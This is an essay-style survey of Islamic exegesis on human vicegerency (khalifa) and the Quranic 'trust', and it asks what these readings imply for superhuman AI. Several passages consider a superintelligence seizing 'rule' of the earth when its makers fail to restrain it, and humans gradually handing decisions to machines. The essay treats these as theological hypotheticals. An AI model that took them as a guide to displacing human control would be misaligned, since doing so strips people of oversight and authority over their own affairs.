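# Human vicegerency (khilafa) in Islam and the prospect of superhuman AI

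## The Quran's account of the khalifa and the trust

Khilafa, usually translated "vicegerency", is the role that Muslims understand God to have given human beings on earth. The term comes from *khalifa*, an Arabic noun for someone who succeeds another person, stands in for them, or both. Muslims also used *khalifa* as a political title, "caliph", for the rulers who led their community after Muhammad died in 632. The political role is distinct from the human one, although commentators have often discussed them together.

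The doctrine rests mainly on two short passages of the Quran, which Muslims hold to be God's own speech. In sura (chapter) 2, verse 30, God tells the angels that he is placing a khalifa on earth, and they question his decision. In 33:72, God offers a "trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which decline it, and the human being takes it up. Readers of these verses have long compared humans with angels, jinn and animals. In the 2020s, a few Muslim scholars have extended the comparison to superintelligence, a possible AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. The term refers only to ability, so a superintelligence may or may not be conscious, free or good.

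### The announcement, the names and the prostration

The story in sura 2 begins with God speaking to the angels. In Islamic tradition, God made angels from light. Bodman's *Iblīs* describes them as the workforce of the cosmos, who carry revelation, record each person's deeds and take part in the events of the last day. God tells them that he is placing a khalifa on earth. They ask whether he will put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood, when they already praise him and declare him holy. God replies that he knows what they do not know.

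The verse does not explain how the angels foresaw bloodshed. Writers of tafsir, the Muslim tradition of commentary on the Quran, explained it through the jinn, normally invisible beings of smokeless fire who live in tribes, have families and can choose good or evil. The historian and commentator al-Tabari (died 923) passed on reports that jinn lived on earth before humans, corrupted it and shed blood there, until an army of angels slaughtered them and drove the survivors to islands and mountainsides. If so, the angels expected humans to behave as the jinn had. However, these reports come from outside the sura, and they imply a theory of the khalifa in which humans are the successors of the jinn.

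God then teaches Adam "the names, all of them" (2:31). He presents the bearers of the names and challenges the angels to name them. The angels cannot, and admit that they know only what he has taught them. Adam tells them the names at God's command, and God reminds them that he knows the hidden things of the heavens and the earth, including what the angels have kept to themselves (2:33).

Scholars disagree about whether this answers the angels' question. Bodman thinks that God asserts his prerogative without answering the objection, though the naming scene shows that Adam is superior in at least some respects. Hussain (2024), in *Adam and the names*, argues that there is an answer, and that readers miss it because they assume the names Adam learned were those of animals, as in Genesis 2. In Genesis Rabbah, a Jewish commentary on Genesis, God promises the angels that man will be wiser than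 they are, and Adam proves it by naming the ox, the camel, the ass and the horse unaided. In the Quran, God teaches Adam the names beforehand, so repeating them does not show that he is wiser than the angels, who were not taught them. It also does not address their worry about bloodshed.

Hussain also points out that the pronouns in 2:31 and 2:33 ("displayed *them*", "*their* names") are masculine plurals, which Arabic speakers normally use only for rational beings. He concludes that God showed Adam his future descendants, above all the righteous ones. Adam then introduced them to the angels, who learned that their prediction would be true of some humans but not others. Hussain traces this reading to a family of transmitters in the first half of the eighth century. Early exegetes also proposed other explanations for the pronouns, such as that Adam learned the names of the angels, or of every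 kind of thing, including humans.

The grammar is strong evidence against a list made up only of animals, but weaker evidence for the descendants over the other two solutions, which also fit the pronouns. To favour the descendants, Hussain relies on his view that the scene must answer the angels' objection, which Bodman does not assume. If Adam's knowledge qualified him as khalifa, a machine that knew more might look like a better candidate, though Adam's knowledge was itself a gift. If God was pointing to righteous descendants, greater knowledge would give the machine no claim. The angels' objection had some basis on either reading, since later in the same sura God accuses the Israelites of shedding one another's blood, using the same verb as the angels (2:84).

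God next orders the angels to prostrate before Adam, and all do except Iblis, who refuses out of pride and becomes an unbeliever (2:34). God gave the order to angels, which suggests that Iblis was one, but 18:50 places him among the jinn, and Muslims have argued over the point ever since. In 7:12 he says he is better than Adam because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. In tradition he becomes Satan, who can tempt humans but cannot force them. Adam and his wife then live in a garden, eat from the one tree God had forbidden, and go down to the earth, which is to be their home "for a time" (2:35–36). God had announced a khalifa on earth before any of this happened, so in the order of the story the earthly role does not begin as a punishment.

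### David and the plural forms

Liew notes in *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah* that the singular khalifa occurs only twice in the Quran. The other occurrence is in 38:26, where God tells the prophet-king David that he has made him a khalifa on earth. God immediately commands David to judge between people with truth and not to follow his own desires, because those who stray from God's path face severe punishment for forgetting the Day of Reckoning. David is therefore given a stated task, unlike Adam in 2:30. Translators must decide how much authority the noun should convey. On Alim, a website that collects English versions, one translator calls David "a vicegerent in the earth" and another "an authority in the land".

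David also appears in the report that Hussain links with the naming scene. In this hadith, a saying that Muslims attribute to Muhammad, God shows Adam all his offspring, each with a gleam of light between the eyes. The light of one of them, David, amazes Adam, who gives him forty years of his own life. The hadith does not mention the khalifa, but Adam and David are the only two individuals to whom God gives that title in the Quran.

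The plural, *khala'if*, applies to more people. In 6:165, God has made "you", the people the verse addresses, khala'if of the earth and has raised some above others to test them in what he has given them. *Quran 6:165 Translations* includes both A. J. Arberry's "viceroys" and another version's "successors", which suggest quite different relations to God. In 35:39, God has again made "you" khala'if on earth, and whoever disbelieves will bear the consequences of that disbelief, which brings only more loss. In these verses, holding the position is not a sign of God's approval, since people who hold it can fail the test.

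Other verses use the same root for one people replacing another. In 24:55 God promises those who believe and do good that he will make them successors on earth, as he did with others before them. Modern authors take their term for humanity's commission on earth, istikhlaf, from the verb in this verse, *istakhlafa*. More unusually, God says in 43:60 that he could have put angels on the earth as successors if he had wished. A non-human successor is therefore conceivable within the Quran, but God would be the one to install it.

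### The trust

The trust appears in 33:72, the second-to-last verse of sura 33, which does not name Adam. God offers the trust (*amana*) to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which decline to carry it and are afraid of it. The human being (*al-insan*) carries it, and the verse ends by describing him as *zalum* and *jahul*, unjust and ignorant. Both adjectives are intensive, so some translators write "constantly unjust" or "most unjust". According to 33:73, the last verse, God will punish the hypocrites and the idolaters, men and women, and will turn in mercy to the believing men and women.

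The verse's closing description of the human being seems to have embarrassed translators, since their renderings vary widely. In the collection *Quran 33:72*, Ali Qarai keeps close to the Arabic with "most unjust and ignorant", while Ahmad Ali has "a faithless ignoramus". Others soften the description with bracketed words that are not in the Arabic, making the human unjust "to himself" or ignorant "of the consequences". Translators disagree more seriously about the verb. *The Clans, The Coalition, The Combined Forces, The Allies*, a web page that compares dozens of English versions of the verse, includes a few translators who take "carry" to mean "betray". In their versions, the heavens and the earth refused to betray the trust, and only the human being betrayed it. That reverses the story, since nature then kept the trust by obeying God. Most of the translators on the page have the human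 being bear the trust or undertake it.

In ordinary Arabic, an amana is something one person leaves in another's keeping and expects to get back intact. The verse does not specify what God deposited, and exegetes proposed many answers. IslamQA, a popular website of religious rulings, teaches a common one, that God offered obedience to his commands, with reward for those who did well and punishment for those who neglected their duties. The site is better evidence of what Muslims learn today than of what the first commentators thought.

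Muslim theologians call this condition taklif, which means being under God's commands and answerable for obeying them. A person under taklif is a mukallaf. The term belongs to kalam, the branch of Islamic learning that defends doctrine by argument. Its main schools are the Mu'tazili, the Ash'ari and the Maturidi. Jinn are also under taklif. In 51:56 God says that he created both jinn and humans only to serve him, and Bodman notes that jinn have the same religious duties as humans and will also face judgement. Of the two, 33:72 mentions only the human being. But taklif is not limited to creatures of flesh and clay, so a theologian who wants to exclude machines from it needs a better reason than that they are not human.

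### Gaps in the wording

*The Thematic Domain of Human Succession from God* (2025) begins its list of long-standing questions about the khalifa with "Who is the successor of whom?" Neither 2:30 nor 38:26 contains the phrase "khalifa of God", so a reader can supply God and translate "deputy", or supply earlier inhabitants of the earth and translate "successor". Bodman observes that English translators tend to prefer "deputy", while Muslim interpreters more often prefer "successor". Liew shows in *The Caliphate of Adam* that the exegetes' reasons for their readings changed over the centuries, partly because they shared a vocabulary with jurists and theologians who wrote about the caliphate.

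Whether khalifa means successor or deputy matters a good deal for the prospect of superhuman AI. If humans are khalifa only in the sense that they came after the jinn, nothing in the word itself prevents something else from coming after them. A deputy, by contrast, is appointed to a post, and another being would not gain that post by displacing the deputy. Ghaffar (2026), in *History and political Theology*, compares the Quran with Syriac Christian ideas of kingship and finds that it does not allow for one group of believers to replace another. He takes khalifa to stress humanity's political nature and each individual's continuous accountability to the Creator. Because he is writing about religious communities and messianic kings, his finding bears only indirectly on whether another kind of being could replace humans altogether.

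It is also uncertain whether the khalifa of 2:30 is Adam alone. The noun is singular and the story goes on to concern one man, so Johnston's *Adam as God's Khalīfa* treats its application to the whole human race as an extension from Adam. The extension has good support. Adam sheds no blood in the Quran, so the angels' complaint makes more sense if they meant his descendants, and the plurals of 6:165 and 35:39 address people in general. Those verses do not settle whether every person holds the position equally or whether some, like David, hold it in a fuller sense.

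Muslims have often treated the khalifa and the trust as one idea, which is understandable because both passages set humans apart from other creatures, contain a harsh judgement of human character, and show God going ahead regardless. Both also use the verb *'arada*: God "presents" the bearers of the names to the angels in 2:31 and the trust to the heavens in 33:72. But the word amana (trust) does not occur in the story of Adam in sura 2, the word khalifa does not occur in 33:72, and no verse equates the two. Some English translations add the link. Among the versions in *The Clans, The Coalition, The Combined Forces, The Allies*, one explains the trust in brackets as "Our deputation" and another as freedom of choice and "being God's vice-gerent", but none of these words are in the Arabic.

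The two scenes also differ in how humans receive their role. In 2:30 God appoints a khalifa without asking Adam whether he agrees. In 33:72 God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which decline without being rebuked, and the human being accepts it. Interpreters who identify the khalifa with the bearer of the trust therefore combine God's appointment with human acceptance. If the two are kept separate, one can argue that humans might lose their position on earth and still be accountable to God.

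### Rule, rank and office

Discussions of the khalifa and the trust usually also cite two verses that contain neither the word khalifa nor amana. According to 17:70, God has honoured the children of Adam, carried them over land and sea, provided them with good things and preferred them above many of his creatures. According to 45:13, he has made everything in the heavens and on earth serviceable to them. This is called taskhir, and it covers more than human control, since the sun serves people who have no power over it.

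English words such as "dominion" and "stewardship" blur what these verses describe, so this section uses three plainer terms. *Rule* is actual control of the earth, the power to decide what happens to its land, animals and people. *Rank* is worth among creatures. *Office* is a commission from God for which the holder is accountable. These terms are for convenience and do not translate any set of three Arabic words. A single verse can involve more than one. David, for instance, has rule as a king, and 38:26 also gives him an office, with instructions and a warning.

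Honour, control and duty can also occur separately. Iblis claims a higher rank because fire is better than clay, and treats this as a reason to disobey. The angels point to their record of worship, which God does not dispute, but he still places the khalifa on earth. A tyrant may control a great deal without gaining honour by it, and a prisoner who controls almost nothing still has duties to God if the trust means taklif.

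These terms help separate worries about superhuman AI that are often raised together. One is that AI could seize the human role. A superintelligence might well take over rule if it became able to outplan every government and its makers failed to restrain it. Whether it would also outrank humans depends on what God values in a creature, and intelligence may be only part of that. Office is harder to take by force, just as someone who storms an embassy does not become the ambassador. A machine in control of the earth would hold the human office only if God had commissioned it or if the office were nothing more than control.

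Another worry is that humans could give up the role without machines seizing it. They could hand over decisions one at a time, because the machines decided better, until humans made few themselves. This would transfer rule to the machines, but whether the office could go with it depends partly on which verse one starts from. Humans took up the trust in 33:72 and so can perhaps put it down, but Adam has no obvious way to resign in 2:30, because God appoints him without his having taken anything up.

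The role could also lose its meaning while humans still held it. This could happen if machines did all the work that God's commission had once required, even if no machine claimed the commission and no human renounced it. God told David to judge between people with truth. It is not clear what a judge would have to do to obey that command if he knew that a machine had already reached a fairer verdict.

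## Successor or deputy: the commentators from the seventh to the fourteenth century

The earliest commentators mostly took khalifa to mean "successor". Liew names three of them, Mujahid ibn Jabr (died 721), Muqatil ibn Sulayman (died 767) and Sufyan al-Thawri (died 777). They took the khalifa of 2:30 to be Adam and humankind in general, who succeeded the jinn or angels that had lived on earth before them. On this reading, God did not delegate any of his own authority to humans.

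Exegetes also had a political reason to prefer "deputy". The Umayyads, who ruled the Muslim empire from 661 to 750, claimed the title *khalifat Allah*, "God's khalifa", and a commentator who read that title into the story of Adam would have given it scriptural support. In *The Term "Khalifa" in Early Exegetical Literature* (1988), the historian Wadad al-Qadi argues, according to Liew's summary, that exegetes of the period generally did not go to great lengths to legitimate Umayyad rule by linking the Quranic khalifa with the reigning caliph. Her finding counts against the suspicion that the human khilafa began as court propaganda. It does not show that exegetes chose "successor" as a protest against the dynasty, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions, so claims that they were influenced by the Umayyads, or resisted them, need further evidence.

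### The opinions al-Tabari collected

Much of what early exegetes thought about the verse survives because al-Tabari recorded it, usually with the names of those who passed it down. Fadzli Adam (2001), in *The Concept of Khilafah According to Selected Sunni and Shi'i Qur'anic Commentaries*, goes through al-Tabari's discussion in detail. The exegetes disagreed about the word *ja'il* in God's announcement, which can mean that he is making, creating or appointing a khalifa. Al-Hasan al-Basri (died 728) and Qatada (died 736) took it in the general sense of doing or making, while al-Dahhak (died 723) preferred "creating". Al-Tabari sided with al-Hasan and Qatada but explained the word more narrowly, to mean that God was installing a successor.

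If God created the khalifa as such, humans could be khalifa by nature, but if he appointed one, Adam could have been human first and khalifa afterwards. Al-Tasnim, a modern Twelver Shi'i commentary, considers the possibility that Adam lived for a time without the position. However, God says that he is placing a khalifa on the earth, not that he is making Adam a khalifa. This wording may only mean that the earth had not had one before.

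Al-Tabari derived the noun *khalifa* from *khalafa*, to take someone's place, and used the political title as an illustration. He explained that people call the supreme ruler khalifa because he replaces the ruler before him and takes over his affairs. A caliph in this sense is the successor to an earlier ruler, so the explanation does not need to mention God.

Al-Tabari then had to decide whose place the khalifa of 2:30 takes. Ibn Ishaq (died 768), best known for his biography of Muhammad, thought the word meant someone who would settle and inhabit the earth. Al-Tabari disagreed, citing a report from Muhammad's cousin Ibn Abbas (died 687) that jinn had lived there before Adam. In another report, al-Hasan al-Basri identified the khalifa with Adam's children, who succeed their father and then one another, generation after generation. Ibn Zayd held a similar opinion but denied that any creature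 had lived on earth before Adam, so the successor reading does not depend on the story of the jinn.

The idea of a deputy comes from a report that al-Tabari traced to Ibn Abbas, Ibn Mas'ud (died about 653) and other companions of Muhammad. In it the angels ask God what this khalifa will be, and God replies that he will have offspring who corrupt the earth, envy one another and kill one another. Al-Tabari inferred that the khalifa himself was not one of the killers, but God's khalifa, who would judge among creatures on God's behalf. Adam held this position, and so does any descendant who takes Adam's place by obeying God and judging justly. Al-Hasan's reading includes far more people, because it counts anyone who succeeds their father, even a murderer.

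Ibn Abbas is thus cited both for the view that the khalifa succeeded the jinn and for the view that he represents God. He could have believed both, since Adam could have followed the jinn and also judged on God's behalf. But later Muslims often credited opinions to famous companions, so these reports are better evidence of what exegetes were discussing by about 900 than of what Ibn Abbas thought in the seventh century.

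Commentators also disagreed about what "the earth" in 2:30 meant. According to Ibn Sabit (died 736), it meant Mecca. Al-Tabari and most others took it to mean the earth in general. Ibn Kathir (died 1373), a Syrian commentator who drew heavily on al-Tabari, judged the chain of transmitters behind Ibn Sabit's report to be weak.

### How "deputy of God" gained ground

Modern scholars give different dates for the rise of the deputy reading. *Interpretation of the word "Khalīfa" in the Qur'anic interpretations*, a survey of commentaries from roughly the eighth to the twelfth century, puts the change at the end of the third Islamic century, around 900. Until then, most exegetes had seen humans as the successors of jinn or angels. Some now argued that the earth had been empty before Adam, and that khalifa meant the khalifa of God, a title that covered Adam and his descendants. Liew places the change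 in the twelfth century. Al-Baghawi (died 1122), Ibn al-Jawzi (died 1200) and al-Razi (died 1209) all emphasised that Adam, as khalifat Allah, carried out God's rulings, commands and punishments.

The dates probably differ because the scholars are looking for different things. Al-Tabari, who died in 923, already described a khalifa who represented God. Liew is tracing the caliphs' own title and its list of duties, which exegetes had not previously used to explain 2:30. If this explains the difference, the idea appeared around 900 and took at least two centuries to become a standard part of the commentaries. Even then, some exegetes did not mention it and others opposed it.

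Liew attributes the change to the growth of Sunni political theory. In the eleventh century, jurists and theologians set out systematically what a caliph was for. Al-Mawardi (died 1058) did so in a manual of government and al-Ghazali (died 1111) in a work of theology. The duties they gave the caliph closely resemble those that later exegetes gave Adam. Al-Mawardi also wrote a commentary on the Quran, so some authors worked on both subjects.

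In *The Caliphate of Adam*, Liew adds that the Sunni Revival of the eleventh and twelfth centuries sped up this process. Sunni scholars were then consolidating their doctrine after a period of Shi'i political power. They came to treat the legitimacy of the first four caliphs as settled, and cited the promise of succession in 24:55 to defend it. Al-Tha'labi (died 1035) saw the verse as a clear sign that Abu Bakr, the first caliph, had ruled rightfully. Al-Razi and al-Qurtubi (died 1272) later used it against the Shi'i claim that Muhammad had designated his cousin Ali to succeed him.

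Scholars disagree about whether the exegetes were supporting the people in power. Fadzli Adam takes al-Tabari's remark about the supreme ruler as a sign that al-Tabari accepted Umayyad and then Abbasid authority. Liew denies that exegetes used such verses to legitimate the caliphate, since doing so would have been disastrous for a scholar's reputation. Al-Tabari's remark is poor evidence of his politics, because he is explaining why people call any ruler khalifa, including a bad one. Liew's argument about reputation is also hard to test. Liew has better evidence in the similar wording of the commentaries and the books on the caliphate. Shared learning could explain this similarity even if the exegetes had no wish to please a ruler.

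Some exegetes of this period were more interested in language than in government. Al-Zamakhshari (died 1144), a Mu'tazili and a specialist in Arabic, asked why God used the singular noun "khalifa" if he meant Adam and his descendants. He answered that Arabic speakers can name a whole clan after its ancestor, so "khalifa" can mean Adam and all his descendants, just as "Hashim" can mean all the descendants of Hashim. Al-Tasnim lists al-Zamakhshari among those who restrict the title to Adam in person, perhaps because he first applies the noun to Adam as an individual. This seems to be a mistake, since the comparison with Hashim would be pointless if only one man held the title.

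Al-Qurtubi tied the verse to government more explicitly than earlier commentators had. He called it the basis for appointing a caliph whom people hear and obey, to unite the community and carry out the law. His commentary on the verse includes a full legal treatment of the caliphate, including arguments against the Shi'i position.

Ibn Kathir repeated part of this treatment a century later, although he thought that khalifa in 2:30 meant humankind. In the abridged English version on Alim's *Surah 2. Al-Baqara, Ayah 30*, he takes the word to mean people who reproduce generation after generation. He reasons that God cannot have meant Adam specifically, because God would not then have allowed the angels to speak of corruption and bloodshed. But the legal material that follows is about a single ruler, who must be a responsible adult Muslim man from the Quraysh, Muhammad's tribe. He must also be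 upright, physically able, knowledgeable about war and politics, and capable of independent legal judgement.

In the legal material, Ibn Kathir also holds that an immoral caliph should stay in office unless he shows clear unbelief. Scholars disagreed about whether a caliph could resign. There was a precedent in Muhammad's grandson al-Hasan ibn Ali, who was praised for surrendering the position to his rival Mu'awiya, but Ibn Kathir attributes the surrender to necessity. Ibn Kathir discusses the human khalifa and the political one under the same verse, but he does not equate them. He does not apply the political rules to humanity or ask whether the species could resign, and one of those rules, the requirement to belong to the Quraysh, makes no sense for the human race.

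### Shi'i readings

Twelver Shi'is hold that authority after Muhammad belonged to Ali and then to eleven of his descendants, whom they call the Imams. They too debated whether the khalifa was a successor or a deputy, but those who chose "deputy" had the Imams in mind as well as Adam. Al-Tasnim quotes reports in which Adam is God's first khalifa. In one from Ali, God says before creating Adam that he will make prophets, messengers, righteous servants and guided Imams from Adam's offspring, and that they will be his khalifas over his creation. In another, Adam tells the angels the names of God's "proofs", a Shi'i term for people who make God's will known, and the angels realise that these people deserve the position more than the angels do. Hussain reads the scene similarly, but the Shi'i report is more specific about who the righteous descendants are.

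*Al-Tasnim* sets out five opinions about who holds the title. One confines it to Adam, and *Al-Tasnim* counts al-Tabrisi (died 1153), a major Shi'i exegete, among its supporters. Others extend it to all perfect human beings, to pious believers, or to everyone, including unbelievers. *Al-Tasnim* itself prefers the view that God gave the position to humanity as such, and that individuals hold it to the extent that they know God's names and live accordingly. On this view, prophets hold it fully, ordinary believers hold it weakly, and some people have only the capacity for it.

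Treating vicegerency as a matter of degree avoids a difficulty in al-Tabari's account, which gives the position only to the just. The role could then belong to the whole species and still be something a person has to live up to. But this reading relies on taking "the names" in 2:31 as names of God, which the verse does not specify, and its proponents have to explain the plural pronouns that led other exegetes to think the names were those of people or angels.

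Not all Shi'i exegetes accept that humans are God's deputies. WikiShia's *Verse of Human Vicegerency* reports that "many commentators" think it impossible for humans, even prophets, to succeed God, and hold instead that humans succeeded earlier inhabitants of the earth. The article is a draft and cites only two modern commentaries for this opinion, so "many" may be an exaggeration. But even two show that the disagreement over successor and deputy does not split neatly between Sunnis and Shi'is.

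### How the angels knew, and why they asked

The comparison with the jinn was one of several explanations of how the angels could foresee bloodshed. In the report from Ibn Abbas and Ibn Mas'ud, God tells them. According to WikiShia, al-Tabrisi also thought that they had learned it from God. Ibn Kathir suggested that they understood human nature, since God had said that he would create man from clay. Al-Qurtubi argued from the title itself that a khalifa settles disputes and restrains people from injustice, and so would have nothing to do among creatures who never wronged one another.

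Al-Qurtubi's explanation is ingenious, but it assumes that the khalifa is a judge or ruler. The comparison with the jinn suits a commentator who already sees humans as the earth's next occupants. If God told the angels directly, either reading is possible. The angels' foreknowledge therefore does not help much in deciding what the word means.

The angels' question was also awkward because they seem to be arguing with God, and Muslims regard angels as obedient. Ibn Kathir, in Alim's version, notes that the Quran describes them as not speaking before God does. He therefore denies that they were disputing the decision or envied Adam's children, and says they wanted to understand the wisdom of the decision. They were asking why, if God wanted worshippers and already had them, he would create others who would cause trouble. Ibn Kathir explains God's answer as meaning that the benefit outweighs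 the harm, because God will raise prophets, martyrs, scholars and other righteous people among Adam's children.

Most exegetes in these sources agree that the angels were asking for an explanation. Al-Tasnim supports this reading by citing the emphatic particle that begins God's announcement, which made it clear to the angels that he had decided and kept them from objecting. They responded with a respectful question, and by contrasting bloodshed with praise they showed how much they cared about what God loves.

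Ibn Kathir also records a less flattering explanation, from al-Razi and others, that the angels were asking to live on the earth instead of Adam's children. God's reply would mean that he knew better than they did whether this would be good for them. In some Shi'i material, the angels have an even more personal stake. Al-Tusi (died 1067) passed on a report from Ibn Abbas that God was addressing only the angels who had settled on earth after the jinn. Al-Tasnim connects this with another report, in which God tells them that he is replacing them and taking them up from the earth. They find this hard because worship will be more difficult for them back in heaven.

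Hussain, unlike Ibn Kathir, calls the angels' words an objection. God's remark in 2:33 about what they have been hiding gives some support to this reading, since it would be odd if they had only asked an honest question. Ibn Kathir records an opinion that might explain the remark, that God was alluding to Iblis, who was among the angels but not like them.

The disagreement has some bearing on non-human claims to the earth. If the angels only wanted an explanation, no one was competing with Adam. If al-Razi's explanation is right, the angels had asked for the earth and God had turned them down, even though they behaved better than humans. A machine that kept every rule humans break would be in much the same position, and its good conduct would be no reason to expect it to receive the human role.

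### Can God have a deputy?

Some Muslims argued that God cannot have a deputy. Liew identifies Ibn Atiyya (died 1147), from Muslim Spain, as the exegete who most explicitly opposed reading "khalifa of God" into the Quran. The best-known version of the argument comes from Ibn Taymiyya (died 1328), a theologian who worked mainly in Damascus. He argued that a khalifa takes the place of someone who has died or is absent, and that no one can take God's place because God is living, watches over everything and is never absent.

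Ibn Taymiyya cited two traditions to support his view that no one can be God's khalifa, because a khalifa stands in for someone absent and God cannot be absent. In the first, someone addressed Abu Bakr as God's khalifa, and he is said to have answered that he was the khalifa of God's messenger. Muhammad had died, so Abu Bakr could succeed him in the ordinary sense. The second is a traveller's prayer that Muslims trace to Muhammad, in which God acts as khalifa by looking after the family that the traveller leaves at home.

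*Interpretation of the word "Khalīfa" in the Qur'anic interpretations* gives the same definition: a khalifa is literally a present person who replaces an absent one. The modern Shi'i opponents whom WikiShia cites also think that succeeding God would imply his absence from the earth and would make the successor share in his divinity. They add that a creature known for corruption and bloodshed is unfit to represent him.

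Defenders of the title answered that absence is only one reason to appoint someone. Al-Raghib al-Isfahani, who wrote a dictionary of the Quran's vocabulary in about the eleventh century, listed the absence, death or incapacity of the person represented, and also the wish to honour the person appointed. He thought God appoints khalifas for this last reason. Similarly, a king might ask his daughter to open parliament while he sits beside her, though he could do it himself. Al-Baydawi, a thirteenth-century exegete, thought that God does not need a substitute but sends his guidance through prophets because ordinary people cannot receive it directly.

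God might also appoint a khalifa as a test. In 10:14 he makes people successors "to see how ye would behave", in the translation that Fadzli Adam uses, and al-Tabari cites this verse in explaining Adam's appointment. An employer can test an apprentice in this way by putting him in charge of the shop for an afternoon and staying to watch. Such a test depends on the employer being present, whereas Ibn Taymiyya's definition requires the one whose place the khalifa takes to be absent.

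The commentators disagree about whether a khalifa must, by definition, stand in for someone absent, or whether absence is only the usual reason for having one. Ordinary usage supports Ibn Taymiyya, and the Quran never uses the phrase "khalifa of God". Al-Raghib and al-Baydawi show that God could appoint a deputy without being absent, but they need another argument to show that he did so in 2:30. The objection about human wickedness is weaker, because an ambassador who takes bribes is a bad representative but still represents his country until it recalls him.

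Even if Ibn Taymiyya is right, humans may still hold an office from God. David, for example, was khalifa in al-Tabari's view because he succeeded the prophet before him, but God still gave him orders, which Ibn Kathir took to apply to all rulers. Without the title of deputy, humans would still be answerable to God, but they could no longer claim to act in his name and would need some other basis for any authority over the rest of creation.

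### Who may come after humans

Some of the verses that Ibn Kathir cites to explain 2:30 suggest that others may succeed humans in turn, and that these successors need not be human or righteous. Verse 43:60 presents angels as possible successors, and in 7:169 a bad generation takes over from the one before it.

Most successions in the Quran, however, are between human peoples. God made the people of Ad successors after the people of Noah (7:69), and the people of Thamud successors after Ad (7:74). Fadzli Adam describes a pattern in which God settles a people on the land and sends them a messenger, then destroys them when they refuse to listen and puts others in their place. In 10:73 the successors are the few who survived the flood with Noah. Al-Tabari took these stories as warnings to Muhammad's own people that they could suffer the same fate.

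God gives the warning directly in three verses. In 4:133 he says that, if he wishes, he can do away with the people he is addressing and bring others. In 47:38 he tells believers, some of whom are too miserly to spend in his cause, that if they turn away he will replace them with another people, who will not be like them. In 6:133 God, who needs no one and is full of mercy, can remove his listeners and make whatever he wishes succeed them, just as he raised them from the offspring of other people. The verb for "make succeed" here is *istakhlafa*, which also appears in 24:55.

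In each of these verses it is God who replaces people, but only 47:38 makes this depend on what they do. In 4:133 and 6:133 he reminds them that he does not need them, so they cannot base a claim to the earth on his needing them. The threat is not arbitrary, though, since according to 6:131 God does not destroy towns unjustly while their people are unaware.

It is less clear that these verses include non-human successors. "Another people" in 47:38 suggests humans, and in a hadith recorded by al-Tirmidhi, Muhammad identifies them as Persians. The wording of 6:133 is broader, because the Arabic uses *ma* ("whatever") rather than a word for "whoever". But God then compares this succession to how he raised the listeners from earlier people, which again sounds like one human group following another. The clearest verse about a different kind of being is still 43:60, which describes something God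 has not done.

Some exegetes also thought that the sequence had an end. Al-Tabari and al-Zamakhshari took the "you" of 6:165 to mean Muhammad and his people. According to Fadzli Adam, they regarded this community as the last to hold the position. Ibn Kathir applied the verse to human beings in general. Al-Tasnim objects to using 7:69, 10:14 and 27:62 as evidence about humanity, because in context they concern nations that followed earlier nations. This objection weakens the case for a universal human khalifa, but it equally weakens any attempt to use the fall of Ad or Thamud as a precedent for the replacement of the human species.

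The threat in 47:38 is hard to reconcile with Ghaffar's finding that one group of believers does not replace another. He could answer that people who turn away are no longer believers in the relevant sense, or that God threatened a replacement that never took place. Under either answer, humans as a whole would still possess the earth.

A superintelligence that took control of the earth could be khalifa in the sense that al-Tabari gave the political title, since it would have taken the last ruler's place. Al-Tabari also held, in commenting on 6:165, that no khalifa gives way to another without God's consent. This is a weak condition, because most Muslims believe that nothing happens without God's permission, including the victories of tyrants, so any machine that displaced humans would have had it. But God appointed Adam and David to their positions rather than merely permitting them to hold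 them.

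## What the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused

Exegetes agreed that the trust in 33:72 was heavy, but they gave more than a dozen explanations of what it was. Coşkun's study of al-Zamakhshari's commentary on the verse, *Zemahşerî Tefsirinde Emanet Âyeti* (2016), lists many of them, including obedience, reason, prayer, knowledge of God, chastity, the human body and the goods that people leave in one another's care. It also cites Ibn Qutayba (died 889) and Ibn al-Jawzi for the view that the trust was the khilafa itself. Muslims were thus connecting the two passages by the ninth century, though this was one opinion among many.

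### Duties, reason, choice or the Imams

Most early explanations of the trust concern religious duties. *The Elected from the words of the elite* (Al-Qahwaji, 2024) quotes a report from Ibn Abbas that identifies the trust as the duties God imposes, and IslamQA still teaches this. Al-Hasan al-Basri told the story as a series of conversations. The heavens ask what the trust contains, learn that they will be rewarded if they do well and punished if they do badly, and refuse. The earth and the mountains ask the same question and also refuse.

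Al-Qahwaji wrote his article to win back young Muslims attracted to secularism, so it is more useful for its quotations than for its own argument. He quotes Ibn Kathir's remark that the various opinions about the trust all amount to taklif, the acceptance of commands and prohibitions on those terms. Al-Tabari declined to choose a single duty. Since God had not restricted the word "trust", he took it to cover all trusts in religion and between people.

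Al-Baydawi's commentary, *Anwar al-tanzil*, includes reason among the possible meanings of the trust. An argument by the Tunisian exegete Ibn Ashur (died 1973) in *al-Tahrir wa'l-tanwir* favours this reading. According to Coşkun, he held that the trust must be something settled in human nature, because otherwise people whom no revelation had reached would not have taken it up. This is a difficulty for anyone who equates the trust with prayer or fasting, since the verse refers to "the human being" and not "the believer". It is less of a difficulty for Ibn Kathir, who could reply that such people can bear duties nobody has told them about.

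The clearest statements that the trust was free choice are modern. In his commentary, the Egyptian preacher al-Sha'rawi (died 1998) described it as the ability to believe or disbelieve, obey or disobey. He said other creatures declined it because they could not be sure of themselves when the time came to fulfil it. Muhammad Asad (died 1992), whose note on the verse appears on al-quran.info, found most classical explanations laborious and preferred to define the trust as "reason" and "the faculty of volition", both taken from Edward Lane's Arabic dictionary.

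Some Twelver Shi'is gave a different answer. In *al-Kafi*, the hadith collection of al-Kulayni (died 941), the sixth Imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq, says that the trust is the authority of Ali. A commentary attributed to al-Qummi, who lived in the same period, identifies it with the imamate, the position that the Imams held in turn. In this reading, the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused to claim the imamate or take it from its rightful holders, and the human being who did take it was one of Ali's rivals. Coşkun finds that the Shi'i exegetes al-Tusi and al-Tabrisi also recorded Mu'tazili interpretations that don't involve the Imams.

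Al-Suddi (died 744) gave the oddest answer. In his account, Adam wants to visit Mecca and asks the heavens, the earth and the mountains in turn to look after his child. They all refuse, but his son Cain agrees, and Adam comes home to find that Cain has killed his brother. This reading does take "trust" in its everyday sense, but al-Shawkani (died 1834) objected that neither the wording of the verse nor logic supported it.

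### Did the offer happen?

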